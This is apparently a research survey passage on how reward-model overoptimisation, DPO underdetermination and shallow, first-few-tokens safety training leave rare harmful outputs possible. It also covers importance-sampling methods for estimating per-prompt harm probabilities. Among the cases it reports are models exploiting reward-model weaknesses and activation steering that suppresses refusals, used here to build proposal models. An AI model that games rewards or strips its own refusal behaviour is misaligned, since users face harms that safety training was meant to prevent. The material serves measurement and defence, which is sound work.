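Since ordinary reward models seem to have light tails, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* deliberately created heavy ones. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on example conversations, then optimised it with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps using a small reward model trained on human preferences. Before each update, they raised the reward's absolute value to the power κ (1, 6, 8 or 10) and kept its sign. At κ = 8, a reward of 2 becomes 256 and a reward of 3 becomes 6,561, so responses keep the same order but the highest scores have far more influence.

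One experiment compared the KL penalty with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, with the penalty coefficient set to 1. Every ten steps, a stronger reward model not used in training scored responses to 128 held-out prompts, and its score served as a substitute for true quality.

With the KL penalty and κ above 1, the training reward generally kept rising as the model moved away from its starting point, but the stronger reward model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, the stronger model's score usually rose and then levelled off. The same contrast appeared when heavy-tailed noise was added to the reward instead of raising it to a power, and in an experiment where the trained model exploited real weaknesses in a reward model.

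These results agree with the theory, but the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the penalty type. Rényi divergences of order above 1 are never smaller than the KL divergence, so a coefficient of 1 penalises the same change at least as much under Rényi. Raising rewards to a power also changes their scale relative to the coefficient. Under the stated objective, a KL coefficient of 1 is a much weaker constraint against a reward of 6,561 than against a reward of 3, and a larger coefficient might have prevented some of the collapse. The experiments measured average quality, and a test on 128 prompts cannot show whether Rényi penalties made any particular rare harm less likely.

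### Responses outside DPO's training data

Direct preference optimisation has a different blind spot, because it learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs. For a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₀, the loss is

−ln σ(β · [ln(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − ln(π(y₀|x)/π_ref(y₀|x))])

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss depends only on the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Dividing both probabilities by ten does not change it, and the lost probability has to go to other responses. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. The table gives an example with β = 0.1.

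| | Preferred response | Rejected response | All other responses | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Tuned model A | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.192 | 0.49 |
| Tuned model B | 0.08 | 0.0008 | 0.919 | 0.49 |

Models A and B have the same loss, but B gives nearly all its probability to unlabelled responses. If the harmful responses are among these, B could have the same loss on this pair whether it never produces harm or does so 92% of the time.

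Researchers have often found that DPO lowers the probabilities of both responses in a pair. Guo and colleagues explain that both responses start out far more likely than meaningless text, so they have a lot of probability to lose as the network changes. Once the gap between the two responses is large enough, the gradient almost vanishes, and nothing in the loss pushes their probabilities back up.

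They trace the problem to missing comparisons. With unlimited data, DPO's loss separates into two terms. One raises or lowers each response's probability according to how often people prefer it. The other keeps probabilities close to the reference model's and requires no labels, so it could cover every possible response. Standard DPO computes both terms only on labelled pairs, so it doesn't constrain the probabilities of other responses.

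If the second term covered all responses and an optimum existed, every unlabelled response would have its reference probability multiplied by the same constant C. The multiplier would be higher than C for preferred responses and lower for rejected ones. Because the unlabelled responses' probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, C is at most 1 divided by their total probability under the reference model. If that total is 0.9, an unlabelled harm can become at most 11% more likely. It would become rarer only to the extent that the labelled responses' total probability increased.

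Nobody can compute this term over every possible response, so Guo and colleagues' method, PRO, treats all unlabelled responses as one group. Its optimum fixes the group's total probability but not how that probability is divided within the group. They argue that most unlabelled responses start with such low probabilities that they would remain unlikely after moderate increases. This is less reassuring for severe harms, because a response could become a thousand times more likely and still be rare.

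The researchers tested the methods by training the language model Pythia-6.9B on a dataset of 170,000 human comparisons. At β = 0.1, DPO's responses grew much longer during training, and they won less often when another language model compared them with the responses people had favoured. With PRO, both measures stayed close to their initial values. Length is only an indirect sign of underdetermination, however. Average response length also roughly doubled, from 113.6 to 235.6, under KTO, a method whose loss the researchers expected to be free of the problem.

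Another of their experiments is closer to safety training, which often consists of examples of what a model should not do. They labelled individual responses as desired or undesired and discarded 99% of the desired ones. With settings that had worked well on the full dataset, PRO's win rate was 5.57%, and the model generated many repeated and meaningless tokens. Increasing β tenfold and a hundredfold did not fix this. Giving more weight to the term that keeps the model close to its reference raised the win rate to 57.21%. Penalising bad responses can therefore move probability to other bad responses unless something else determines where it goes.

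Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, examine a problem within the labelled pairs. Suppose the reference model is 1,000 times more likely to give a harmful response than the refusal that people prefer. If training reduces this ratio to ten, the DPO loss at β = 0.1 falls from 0.69 to 0.49, although the model still favours the harmful response. The gradient also weakens as the ratio falls, so training may stall before the refusal becomes the more likely response.

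Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if the reference model does not favour the rejected response too strongly. However, the tilted optimum can also favour the harmful response. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies the odds of refusal by about 148, which can still leave the harmful response nearly seven times as likely as refusal. Yang and colleagues accept this as the correct balance between reward and the KL penalty. The problem mainly concerns prompts on which the reference model is usually harmful. A harmful response that is already rare is more exposed to underdetermination, because it may not appear in any labelled pair.

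### What small models and artificial rewards can establish

Small experiments are useful for showing that a mechanism exists. In the two-token test, for example, ordinary training stalled. Experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards show how a KL penalty can fail when extreme scores occur, but they don't measure how often real reward models produce such scores.

The runs described here used models with between about 80 million and 7 billion parameters, mostly with a single stage of preference training and short responses. The effects may differ in size in leading models, and the direction of the difference is uncertain. A larger model might generalise better from common harmful responses to rare ones, making it less important to sample the rare ones during training. It might also start with so few harmful outputs that a proposal model could not learn to find them.

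Researchers can compute the exact probability that a language model assigns to any response they supply, so measuring rarer harms does not always require more samples. Guo and colleagues used this method to track labelled responses during training. Researchers could do the same for harmful responses deliberately kept out of the training data, including ones with probabilities far below one in a million. This would show whether training suppresses specific harms that it never samples, but it would give only a lower bound on the total harm probability, which also includes every other wording of the same harmful content.

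## How base and fine-tuned models differ, prompt by prompt

Developers publish many models in both a base and a fine-tuned version, so researchers can compare the two without training anything. For each prompt, they can test whether raising the base version's probabilities to a single power and rescaling them to sum to one gives the tuned version's probabilities, and whether the same exponent works on other prompts. No positive exponent fits if tuning changed the ranking of responses by probability. Most of these comparisons use harmless tasks, such as picking a number or solving a maths problem. The models went through different mixtures of imitation training, preference training and reinforcement learning, so the results describe the combined effect of these methods.

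### Picking a random number

A request for a random number from 1 to 30 is a favourable case for a single exponent, because every number is an equally good answer. There are also few enough answers to compute the probability of each one.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, did this for 15 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Ansari calculated the probability of each number by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model then stops, so the probability of "1" does not include that of "17". The results have no sampling error, but they leave out unusual ways of splitting a number into tokens.

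The tuned version had lower entropy in all 15 pairs, so its answers were more concentrated. Gemma-3-4B changed the most. Its base version spread its answers almost evenly, while the tuned version answered 17 with a probability of 99.96%. SmolLM2-1.7B changed the least, with the probability of 17 rising from 5.7% to 7.0%.

Raising the base model's probabilities to a power γ above 1 and renormalising would also lower the entropy, but it would keep the answers in the same order. The favourite number changed in 12 of the 15 pairs. In Qwen3-1.7B, for example, tuning cut the base model's favourite, 17, from 18% to 0.04% and raised 15 to 99.3%. A power above 1 would also make any answer with below-average probability rarer. With n possible answers, the powered probabilities add up to at least n · (1/n)^γ, so an answer that starts at p ends at no more than (np)^γ/n, which is less than p when p is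 below 1/n. But in Gemma-3-4B, 17 started slightly below the average of 1/30 and became almost certain.

Some of the changes in favourite mean little. The OLMo-2-7B base model gave its favourite a probability of only 4.5%, compared with 3.3% if all the options were equally likely, so a small change could have produced a different favourite. Prompt format may also explain some of the changes, because base models continued a pattern of two worked examples, while tuned models answered a chat message with the reply already begun. Format is a less likely explanation for Qwen3-1.7B, or for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the probability of 17 fell from 15% to 0.3%.

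Ansari also found that when the range was 1 to 100, base models gave multiples of ten about as much probability as a uniform choice would, and 50 was most often their top choice. Tuned models gave multiples of ten almost no probability. This is weaker evidence than the individual reversals, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one or two numbers will give little to most small groups of numbers.

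These results are consistent with the tilted distribution, which can produce any reordering given suitable rewards. At β = 0.01, the change in Gemma-3-4B would require the reward for 17 to be only about 0.11 points higher than for the other numbers. For most of these models, however, the results rule out a change that depends only on how likely each answer was to begin with.

### Gaps between versions and between training stages

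In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave models explicit probabilities to follow, such as choosing A 70% of the time and B 30%. They made 200 calls for each of five targets and measured the total variation distance between the requested and observed frequencies. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, so a perfect match gives 0.

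In all three families with a matched base model, the instruction-tuned version did worse on average than the base model. The mean distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. The Mistral developers say they tuned their model to imitate example answers, without RLHF, so preference training cannot be the only cause.

The OLMo-2 developers released a checkpoint after every stage of training, which shows where the distance grew:

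| OLMo-2 checkpoint | Mean distance from target | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 | |
| After imitation of example answers | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| After DPO | 0.411 | 0.090 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 0.442 | 0.031 |

About two fifths of the total increase came before preference training began. The reference model for DPO is the checkpoint in the second row, not the raw base model. An exponent fitted between the first and last rows would therefore combine DPO's effect with those of two other methods.

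More training does not always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which continues from the Qwen2.5 base model with trillions of tokens of other text, had a mean distance of 0.168, slightly better than the base model. Jang and colleagues also added varying amounts of the weight difference between a base model and its tuned version back to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.198 with none of the difference to 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it, and the probability of the favourite answer also rose.

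Tuning affected individual targets differently, which these averages hide. For Llama, the distance rose from 0.05 to 0.41 on a fair coin and fell from 0.15 to 0.02 on the 70/30 choice. If every call returned one of the two options, the coin went from about 55/45 to 91/9. An exponent of about 11.5 would produce that change if both versions favoured the same side. The 70/30 choice would need an exponent of about 0.5 if the base model had chosen A too often, or about 4 if it had chosen A too rarely. These figures are rough because the standard error with 200 calls is about 0.035. An observed 55% is therefore hard to distinguish from an even split, and the exponent for the coin could be far from 11.5.

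Jang and colleagues also read log-probabilities from GPT-4o, which has no public base version. On some targets, the top answer's log-probability was more than 14 nats above the second's, which makes the second answer more than a million times less likely. So even a harmless answer that the prompt explicitly asks for can be too rare to find by sampling from a tuned model.

### How much further sharpening helps

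If instruction tuning had already applied an exponent, tuned models should need less extra sharpening than base models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this in *PowerFlow*, where they trained models towards a power of their own distribution to improve mathematical reasoning. An exponent of 4 worked well for base models and 2 for instruction-tuned ones. The researchers attribute this difference to alignment having already sharpened the tuned models.

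Chen and colleagues chose exponents of 4 and 2 as general defaults that gave good accuracy. Taken literally, these values would imply that alignment had applied an exponent of about 2, because successive exponents multiply. But Chen and colleagues did not fit an exponent between any base model and its tuned version, and two of their other results do not match the literal reading.

First, training towards an exact power above 1 in PowerFlow quickly made responses very short, as the length penalty described earlier implies, so the method includes a correction for length. Ordinary preference training need not shorten responses, and in the earlier DPO experiment with Pythia-6.9B they grew much longer.

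The second comes from creative writing. Chen and colleagues trained instruction-tuned models towards an exponent of 0.5, which flattens the distribution. If alignment had only squared the base model's probabilities and renormalised them, this would have restored the base model. But the base models often wrote incoherently, whereas the flattened models wrote more varied text than the instruction-tuned ones, and an automatic judge rated it higher. Alignment must therefore have changed something that flattening did not undo. Chen and colleagues warn that flattening may also bring back harmful content that safety training had suppressed.

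Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether one exponent suits every question. They sampled answers to 20 competition problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with exponents of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. One problem reached its best accuracy only at 16, another was already at 100% at 2, and others did best in between. Average accuracy was 13 percentage points lower with an exponent of 2 for every problem than with the best exponent for each, and 17 points lower with 4. Part of this gap may be noise, since choosing the best of five measured accuracies favours lucky results.

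Their analysis of why more sharpening can help at first and hurt later applies equally to harmful outputs. Near γ = 1, the gap in average log-probability between harmful and harmless responses determines the direction of change, as before. At very large γ, only the most likely response of each kind matters.

Suppose a prompt has 90 harmless responses with a probability of 1% each. One harmful response has a probability of 5%, and a million other harmful responses share another 5%. The average harmful response is much less likely than the average harmless one, so mild sharpening, with an exponent of γ = 1.15, lowers the harm probability from 10% to about 7.4%. However, the single most likely response is harmful, so sharpening further raises the harm probability to 22% at γ = 2 and 87% at γ = 4.

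Xiao and colleagues' method adjusts the exponent for each question. It raises the exponent when the answers that agree with each other also tend to have higher log-probability, and lowers it in the opposite case. They applied it to DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the competition problems was 49.2% with ordinary sampling, 49.4% with a fixed exponent of 4 and 54.9% with the adaptive method. They conclude that reinforcement learning had not removed the differences between questions. However, the adaptive method also takes a majority vote over its samples, which can raise accuracy by itself, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the exponent. The exponents in this study are also those that give the best accuracy, which may differ from any exponent that training applied.

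### Choosing the best temperature for each prompt

A more flexible hypothesis allows each prompt its own setting. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tested a version of it in which the setting is sampling temperature. They fine-tuned 12 models to draw random numbers from named distributions, such as a Gaussian with a given mean. They used two methods, one that trained on the exact probability of each next token and another that trained on sampled answers. Most of the starting models were already instruction-tuned.

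The test used 36 prompts from 12 kinds of distribution that were absent from training. Baldelli and colleagues measured how far the sampled numbers would have to move, on average, to match the target, and divided this by the width of the target's central 90%. They then sampled from the original models at seven temperatures between 0.5 and 5 and picked the best one for each prompt after seeing the results. Even with this advantage, the original model stayed further from the target than both fine-tuned versions for ten of the 12 models. Four examples, including one of the two exceptions, are:

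| Model | Original, temperature 1 | Original, best temperature per prompt | Trained on exact probabilities | Trained on sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.246 | 0.133 | 0.097 | 0.116 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.241 | 0.172 | 0.104 | 0.120 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.635 | 0.190 | 0.149 | 0.112 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.313 | 0.182 | 0.237 | 0.209 |

Choosing a separate temperature for each prompt closed much of the gap for some models, and the uncertainty intervals for Qwen3-14B overlap. The comparison is biased in favour of temperature because it ignores answers that were not valid numbers. The best temperature was most often 3, at which every model gave valid answers less than 30% of the time.

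Changing the temperature fails because it never changes how the model ranks possible next tokens. If a model ranks the correct next digit below several wrong ones, no temperature can make that digit the most likely. The experiment does not rule out raising the probabilities of whole responses to a power, which can change the ranking of next tokens. It also used supervised training on number prompts, without a KL penalty or a reward.

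The same training also changed answers to unrelated requests, such as naming a city or an animal. In Qwen3-14B, the average number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability rose from 3.5 to 536 under the first method. Baldelli and colleagues did not test harmful requests. If the first-token distribution broadened similarly on requests the model normally refuses, tokens that lead to harmful answers could become more common, even though nothing in the training data concerned harm.

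### Why the same KL coefficient acts differently on different prompts

Prompts also differ in how the reward model scores their responses. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, studied this in systems that sample several responses and use a reward model to select one. They rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and describe the upper tail of the scores for each prompt x by a parameter κ(x). The chance that a response scores within u of the maximum is then approximately

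u^(1/κ(x))

A large κ means many responses score close to the maximum, and a small κ means very few do. Hsu and colleagues call the large-κ case heavy-tailed. Because their rewards are bounded, this is a different property from the unbounded heavy tails in catastrophic Goodhart.

To estimate κ for a prompt, they sort the rewards of N sampled responses from highest to lowest and use the top K in a version of the Hill estimator:

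κ ≈ (1/K) · Σ ln[(1 − r₍K+1₎)/(1 − r₍i₎)], summed over the K highest rewards r₍i₎

Across 500 prompts with 1,024 responses each, the estimated tails ranged from light to heavy. With K at about 32, each estimate has a standard error of roughly 18%, which is probably too small to explain that range.

This variation matters for fine-tuning because the tilt changes a response's probability according to how its reward compares with the rewards of all the others. The table shows results for three prompts under the tilted distribution, with β = 0.1 and the formula for κ taken as exact over the whole range of scores. The harmful response is rare enough not to affect the total.

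| κ(x) | Chance that a response scores above 0.9 | Harmful response that scores 0 | Harmful response that scores 1 by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 billion | 4.3 times rarer | 5,100 times likelier |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 2,200 times rarer | 10 times likelier |
| 10 | 8 in 10 | 17,000 times rarer | 1.3 times likelier |

On the first prompt, almost every response scores badly. A harmful response that the reward model correctly scores low therefore loses little probability, because few responses score better. One that it wrongly scores near the maximum gains a lot, because almost no others score as high. On the third prompt, most harmless responses score near the maximum, so harmful responses with low scores become much less likely and those with high scores gain little. The change in probability differs between prompts by a factor of about 4,000 in both columns, even though the KL coefficient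 and the two harmful scores are the same in every row.

Hsu and colleagues use κ to decide how strongly to trust the reward. When κ is small, their method weights responses almost exponentially in the reward, as the ordinary tilt does. When κ is large, the weights grow almost linearly, which limits the influence of the highest scores. They tested the method on general instructions, using a second reward model as the measure of true quality. As N grew, ordinary best-of-N improved at first and then got worse. Using a linear rule for every prompt stopped yielding improvements early, and the adaptive method avoided both problems.

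These experiments changed how a system selects responses, without fine-tuning it. The estimates of κ come from the highest-scoring responses in an ordinary sample. They show how much competition a misjudged harmful response would face on a prompt, but not whether such a response exists or how often the reference model would produce it.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

In an older comparison that did use harmful requests, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 of them to the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B (*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*). An automatic judge rated the Llama base model's answers harmful for 68.6% of the requests and the chat model's for none. For Gemma, the rate was 85.4% for the base model and 2.1% for the chat model.

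To see where the versions differed, the researchers took a harmful answer to each instruction, written by another model with its safeguards removed. At every token of that answer, they computed the KL divergence between the chat and base models' predictions for the next token. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted its continuation much as the base model did.

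The opening words of an answer could alone account for most of the difference in safety between base and fine-tuned models. When Qi and colleagues made the base models begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell to 2.1% for Llama and 1.0% for Gemma.

A single exponent on whole responses would not normally produce this pattern, because it would sharpen the choices at every later token too. The tilted distribution can produce it. For a partial response s, let V(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways in which the reference model might finish it. The optimal probability of the next token v is then

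π*(v|x, s) = π_ref(v|x, s) · V(s followed by v) / V(s)

If every completion of a harmful answer has the same low reward, the two values of V are equal and the next-token probabilities do not change. All of the divergence then comes from the opening tokens, which determine whether the answer will be harmful.

This explanation holds only if the reference model almost never switches to a refusal once it has started a harmful answer. Suppose it would switch one time in a thousand, and that switching raises the reward by four points. At β = 0.25, the optimum would multiply the odds of switching by nearly nine million, so the tuned model would almost always stop and refuse. But the chat models' predictions stayed close to the base models'.

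Qi and colleagues suggest why safety training may miss what a model writes after a harmful opening. People who write example answers seldom begin with dangerous instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever samples a harmful opening, so training almost never penalises what would follow one. Safety training may therefore make harmful openings very rare but leave the chance of harm after one close to its original value.

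The result comes from two 7-billion-parameter chat models from 2023 and 2024, and safety training has changed since then. Qi and colleagues also averaged the divergence over fixed harmful answers, whereas the KL penalty is an average over the tuned model's own outputs. No comparison in this section includes a separate exponent fitted to each harmful request. Fitting one would require the log-probabilities of many harmful and harmless responses to the same request under both the base and tuned models, and Qi and colleagues report only harm rates and average divergences at each token position.

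## Estimating the probability of a harmful output for one prompt

Angell and colleagues measured how often repeated sampling uncovers a harmful answer, using 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They gave each request to five safety-tuned models and collected one answer at temperature 0 (the greedy answer) and 10,000 at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
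|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe under greedy decoding, but when many answers were sampled, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to more of the requests than Qwen did.

The right-hand column is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even for a perfectly safe model. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge's error rate is lower, because a rate of one in 50,000 would be enough to produce the whole 17.9%.

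The column also does not give the harm probability for each request. Estimating a probability p by direct sampling, with a standard error of 10% of p, takes about 100/p responses, or a million for a single request if p is 10⁻⁴. Importance sampling can reduce this number by drawing responses from a model that produces harm more often and then correcting for the difference between the models.

### The estimator

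Let π be the target model, whose harm probability p the researcher wants to know, and let ρ be the proposal model, which generates the samples. Multiplying and dividing each term by ρ gives

p = Σ_{y in E} π(y|x) = Σ_{y in E} ρ(y|x) · [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

The last sum is an average over the proposal model's outputs, so a sample from that model can estimate it. The researcher draws N responses, gives each harmful one the weight w(y) = π(y|x)/ρ(y|x) and each harmless one zero, and takes the mean:

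p̂ = (1/N) · Σ w(yᵢ), summed over the harmful responses in the sample

The estimator p̂ is unbiased if the proposal model can produce every harmful response that the target can. Its expected value is then p for any N, but a single estimate may be far off.

Suppose the target gives harmful response A with probability 2 × 10⁻⁵ and harmful response B with probability 8 × 10⁻⁵, so p is 10⁻⁴. The table compares two proposal models.

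| | Target | Balanced proposal | Weight | Narrow proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Response B | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.4 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | 800 |
| Harmless responses | 0.9999 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | – |

With the balanced proposal, half the samples are harmful and each of those has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the mean is 10⁻⁴. A hundred samples give a relative standard error of 10%, while direct sampling needs a million samples for the same precision.

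The ideal proposal would produce only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the target:

ρ*(y|x) = π(y|x)/p for harmful y, and zero for harmless y

Every response would then have the weight p, and one sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can construct this proposal directly, because that requires knowing p. But it shows that a good proposal must make harmful responses common while preserving the relative probabilities of different kinds of harmful response.

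### When the proposal misses a likely harmful response

The narrow proposal produces harmful outputs as often as the balanced one but almost never produces B, which accounts for 80% of the target's harm. In 1,000 samples, B has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing. Without it, the estimate is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the true value. If B appears once, its weight of 800 raises the estimate to 0.8, which is 8,000 times the true value. The estimator is still unbiased, because the rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates. Reaching a relative standard error of 10% would take 640 million samples, 640 times as many as direct sampling needs.

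Nothing in the sample shows that B is missing. Without B, all the harmful responses have the same weight, and the standard error calculated from them is about 3%. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, warn that the variance calculated from the sample is an unreliable test of convergence for importance sampling estimates.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If h is the harm probability under the proposal, the variance of the estimate is

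(p²/N) · [(1 − h)/h + χ²/h]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the target's harmful responses and the proposal's, with each group's probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. The first term is large when the proposal rarely produces harm, and the second when it produces harm in the wrong proportions. The balanced proposal has a χ² of zero and the narrow one about 3.2 million. The largest contributions to χ² come from the responses that the proposal is least likely to produce, so a sample is least able to reveal the problem when the problem is worst.

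Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that the necessary sample size is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence from the target's harmful responses to the proposal. This equals

(1/h) · exp(KL between the two models' harmful responses)

The exponential can be very large for long answers. If the proposal produces harm half the time but its harmful answers differ from the target's by 0.05 nats per token, the divergence over 200 tokens is 10 nats, and the formula gives about 44,000 samples.

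The formula is only a rough guide when weights vary widely. For the narrow proposal it gives about 280,000 samples, although B appears only once in ten million samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem includes a margin for this variation. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the margin with an exact condition. In a series of increasingly hard problems, the estimate converges to the true probability if and only if w(y)/(pN) shrinks to zero for a typical harmful response y from the target. For B, w/p is eight million, so N must be much larger than that.

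### The reference model as a proposal

The reference model is a natural candidate for the proposal, since it usually produces harm more often than the tuned model. If the tuned model is the exact optimum of KL-regularised training, the weight of a response has a simple form:

w(y) = π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x)

The estimate is the sum of these weights over the harmful reference samples, divided by N. Harmful responses with a low reward contribute little to the estimate, and any whose reward is too high can dominate it.

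The earlier example, in which one in 10,000 of the reference model's responses is harmful, shows how badly this can go wrong. A sample of 100,000 reference responses contains about ten harmful ones. If the reward misjudges 1% of harmful responses, about nine in ten such samples contain none of the misjudged ones. The table gives the estimate at β = 0.25 from a sample that contains none.

| Reward of harmful responses | True harm probability after tuning | Weight of the responses that cause most of it | Typical estimate |
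|---|---|---|---|
| All score −4 | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1% score 0, the rest −4 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1% score +2, the rest −4 | 3 × 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻¹¹ |

The method works very well in the first row, where direct sampling from the tuned model would take about 100 billion responses to find one harmful output. In the second row, the estimate is about 90,000 times too low. In the third, it is more than 200 million times too low, although 100,000 direct samples would contain about 300 harmful responses. The reference model is therefore a good proposal only if training made all kinds of harmful response rarer by similar factors. Drawing some samples directly from the tuned model would reveal the failure in the third row but probably not in the second.

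Real tuned models are not exact optima, so a researcher with access to both models should divide the tuned model's probability for each response by the reference model's, instead of using the reward. Someone who has only the reference model and the reward can estimate Z by averaging exp(r/β) over the same samples, but the result describes the exact optimum rather than the tuned model.

### Building a less safe proposal from the target

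Angell and colleagues start from the target model itself. They adjust its internal activations while it runs, which makes refusals less frequent without any retraining. A single number sets the strength of the adjustment. A stronger adjustment produces more harmful answers but also changes their wording more, so the weights become more uneven. Two further steps keep the proposal close to the target:

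1. In mixing, the software draws each token from a weighted average of the two models' probabilities. If the target's share is α, the ratio of target to proposal probability is at most 1/α for each token.
2. In switching, the less safe variant writes only the first few tokens and the target writes the rest. The ratio for every later token is then exactly 1.

Together these steps limit the weights. With α = 0.5 and a switch after ten tokens, no weight can exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Without the switch, the limit for a 200-token answer would be 2²⁰⁰. Even a weight of 1,024 could ruin an estimate near 10⁻⁴, so the limit prevents only the most extreme errors.

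Switching suits models whose safety depends on the opening words of their answers. Qi and colleagues found that once a harmful answer had begun, two older chat models continued it much as their base models did. If a target often returned to refusing after a harmful opening, a proposal that switched early would produce few harmful samples.

Finally, Angell and colleagues choose the strength, mixing share and switching point that minimise the KL divergence from the ideal proposal ρ*. The same choice gives the target's harmful responses the highest average log-probability. They cannot sample from ρ*, so they generate responses with randomly chosen settings, weight the harmful ones by importance sampling, and use them to score every combination. They run this search on 10% of the requests and use the best combination for all of them.

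For every target model, the chosen settings had a lower squared error than the alternative strengths tested. However, the search can only account for harmful responses that at least one of the random settings produced. A kind of harm that none of them produced would not affect the choice of proposal or, in most cases, the final estimate.

### How accurate the estimates are

On the StrongREJECT requests, estimates from 1,000 proposal samples generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 direct samples. Across their benchmarks, Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. They also estimated how often two models produced sycophancy and made-up facts, using 20 leading questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling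 at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

The reduction is far smaller than the 10,000-fold reduction in the balanced example, probably because real weights vary. It is also hard to verify for rarer harms. If 10,000 direct samples contain ten harmful answers, the 95% confidence interval for the harm probability runs from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. If they contain one, the interval runs from about 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no harm, so it cannot test the lowest estimates. One of these, for a request to Phi-4, was 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low to confirm with any feasible number of direct samples.

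An error-prone judge causes a further problem at low probabilities. Suppose the proposal refuses half as often as the target and the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000. Each flagged refusal has a weight of about 2, so it adds 0.002 to an estimate from 1,000 samples. About 5% of such estimates would include a wrongly flagged refusal. The other 95% would include none and could fall far below 10⁻⁴, even though direct sampling with the same judge and enough samples would give a rate of at least about 10⁻⁴. A very low estimate may therefore happen, by chance, to be closer to the real rate of harm than to the rate at which the judge flags the target's outputs, which is what it is supposed to estimate.

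The method needs access to the target's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to a closed model. Angell and colleagues tested it on single requests to models that do not write out their reasoning first. They also show how to extend the formula to models that do, and to longer conversations, which require a simulated user. In both cases, the weight is a product over more generated text, so it can vary more.

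In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) ran their own version of the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples and averaged five runs. For three kinds of harmful request, its estimates differed from a 10,000-sample reference by 31%, 44% and 129%. This is a weak test of the original method, because harmful outputs were not rare and the proposal hardly made them more frequent. In the first category, 2.6% of the target's samples were harmful, compared with 2.3% of the proposal's. Direct sampling with the same budget would have had a standard error of about 9% there, so importance sampling had little room to improve on it. The result does show that the method's accuracy depends on how good the proposal is.

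Their other experiment, which used a small story-writing model, shows a more general weakness. They built a proposal for stories above a certain toxicity score, then lowered the threshold without drawing new samples. At the original threshold, the estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 3% off. At the lowest threshold, which made the event about seven times as common, it was 58% too low. The proposal had learned to produce the most toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted. An evaluator who changes the definition of harm should therefore build a new proposal.

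### Sampling without a less safe model

Liu and colleagues sample directly from the target model, so they need no separate proposal distribution. Their method generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to group them. At each pause, it copies the partial responses that look more likely to end in harm, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is unbiased for any choice of groups, and the same samples remain valid for a new definition of harm.

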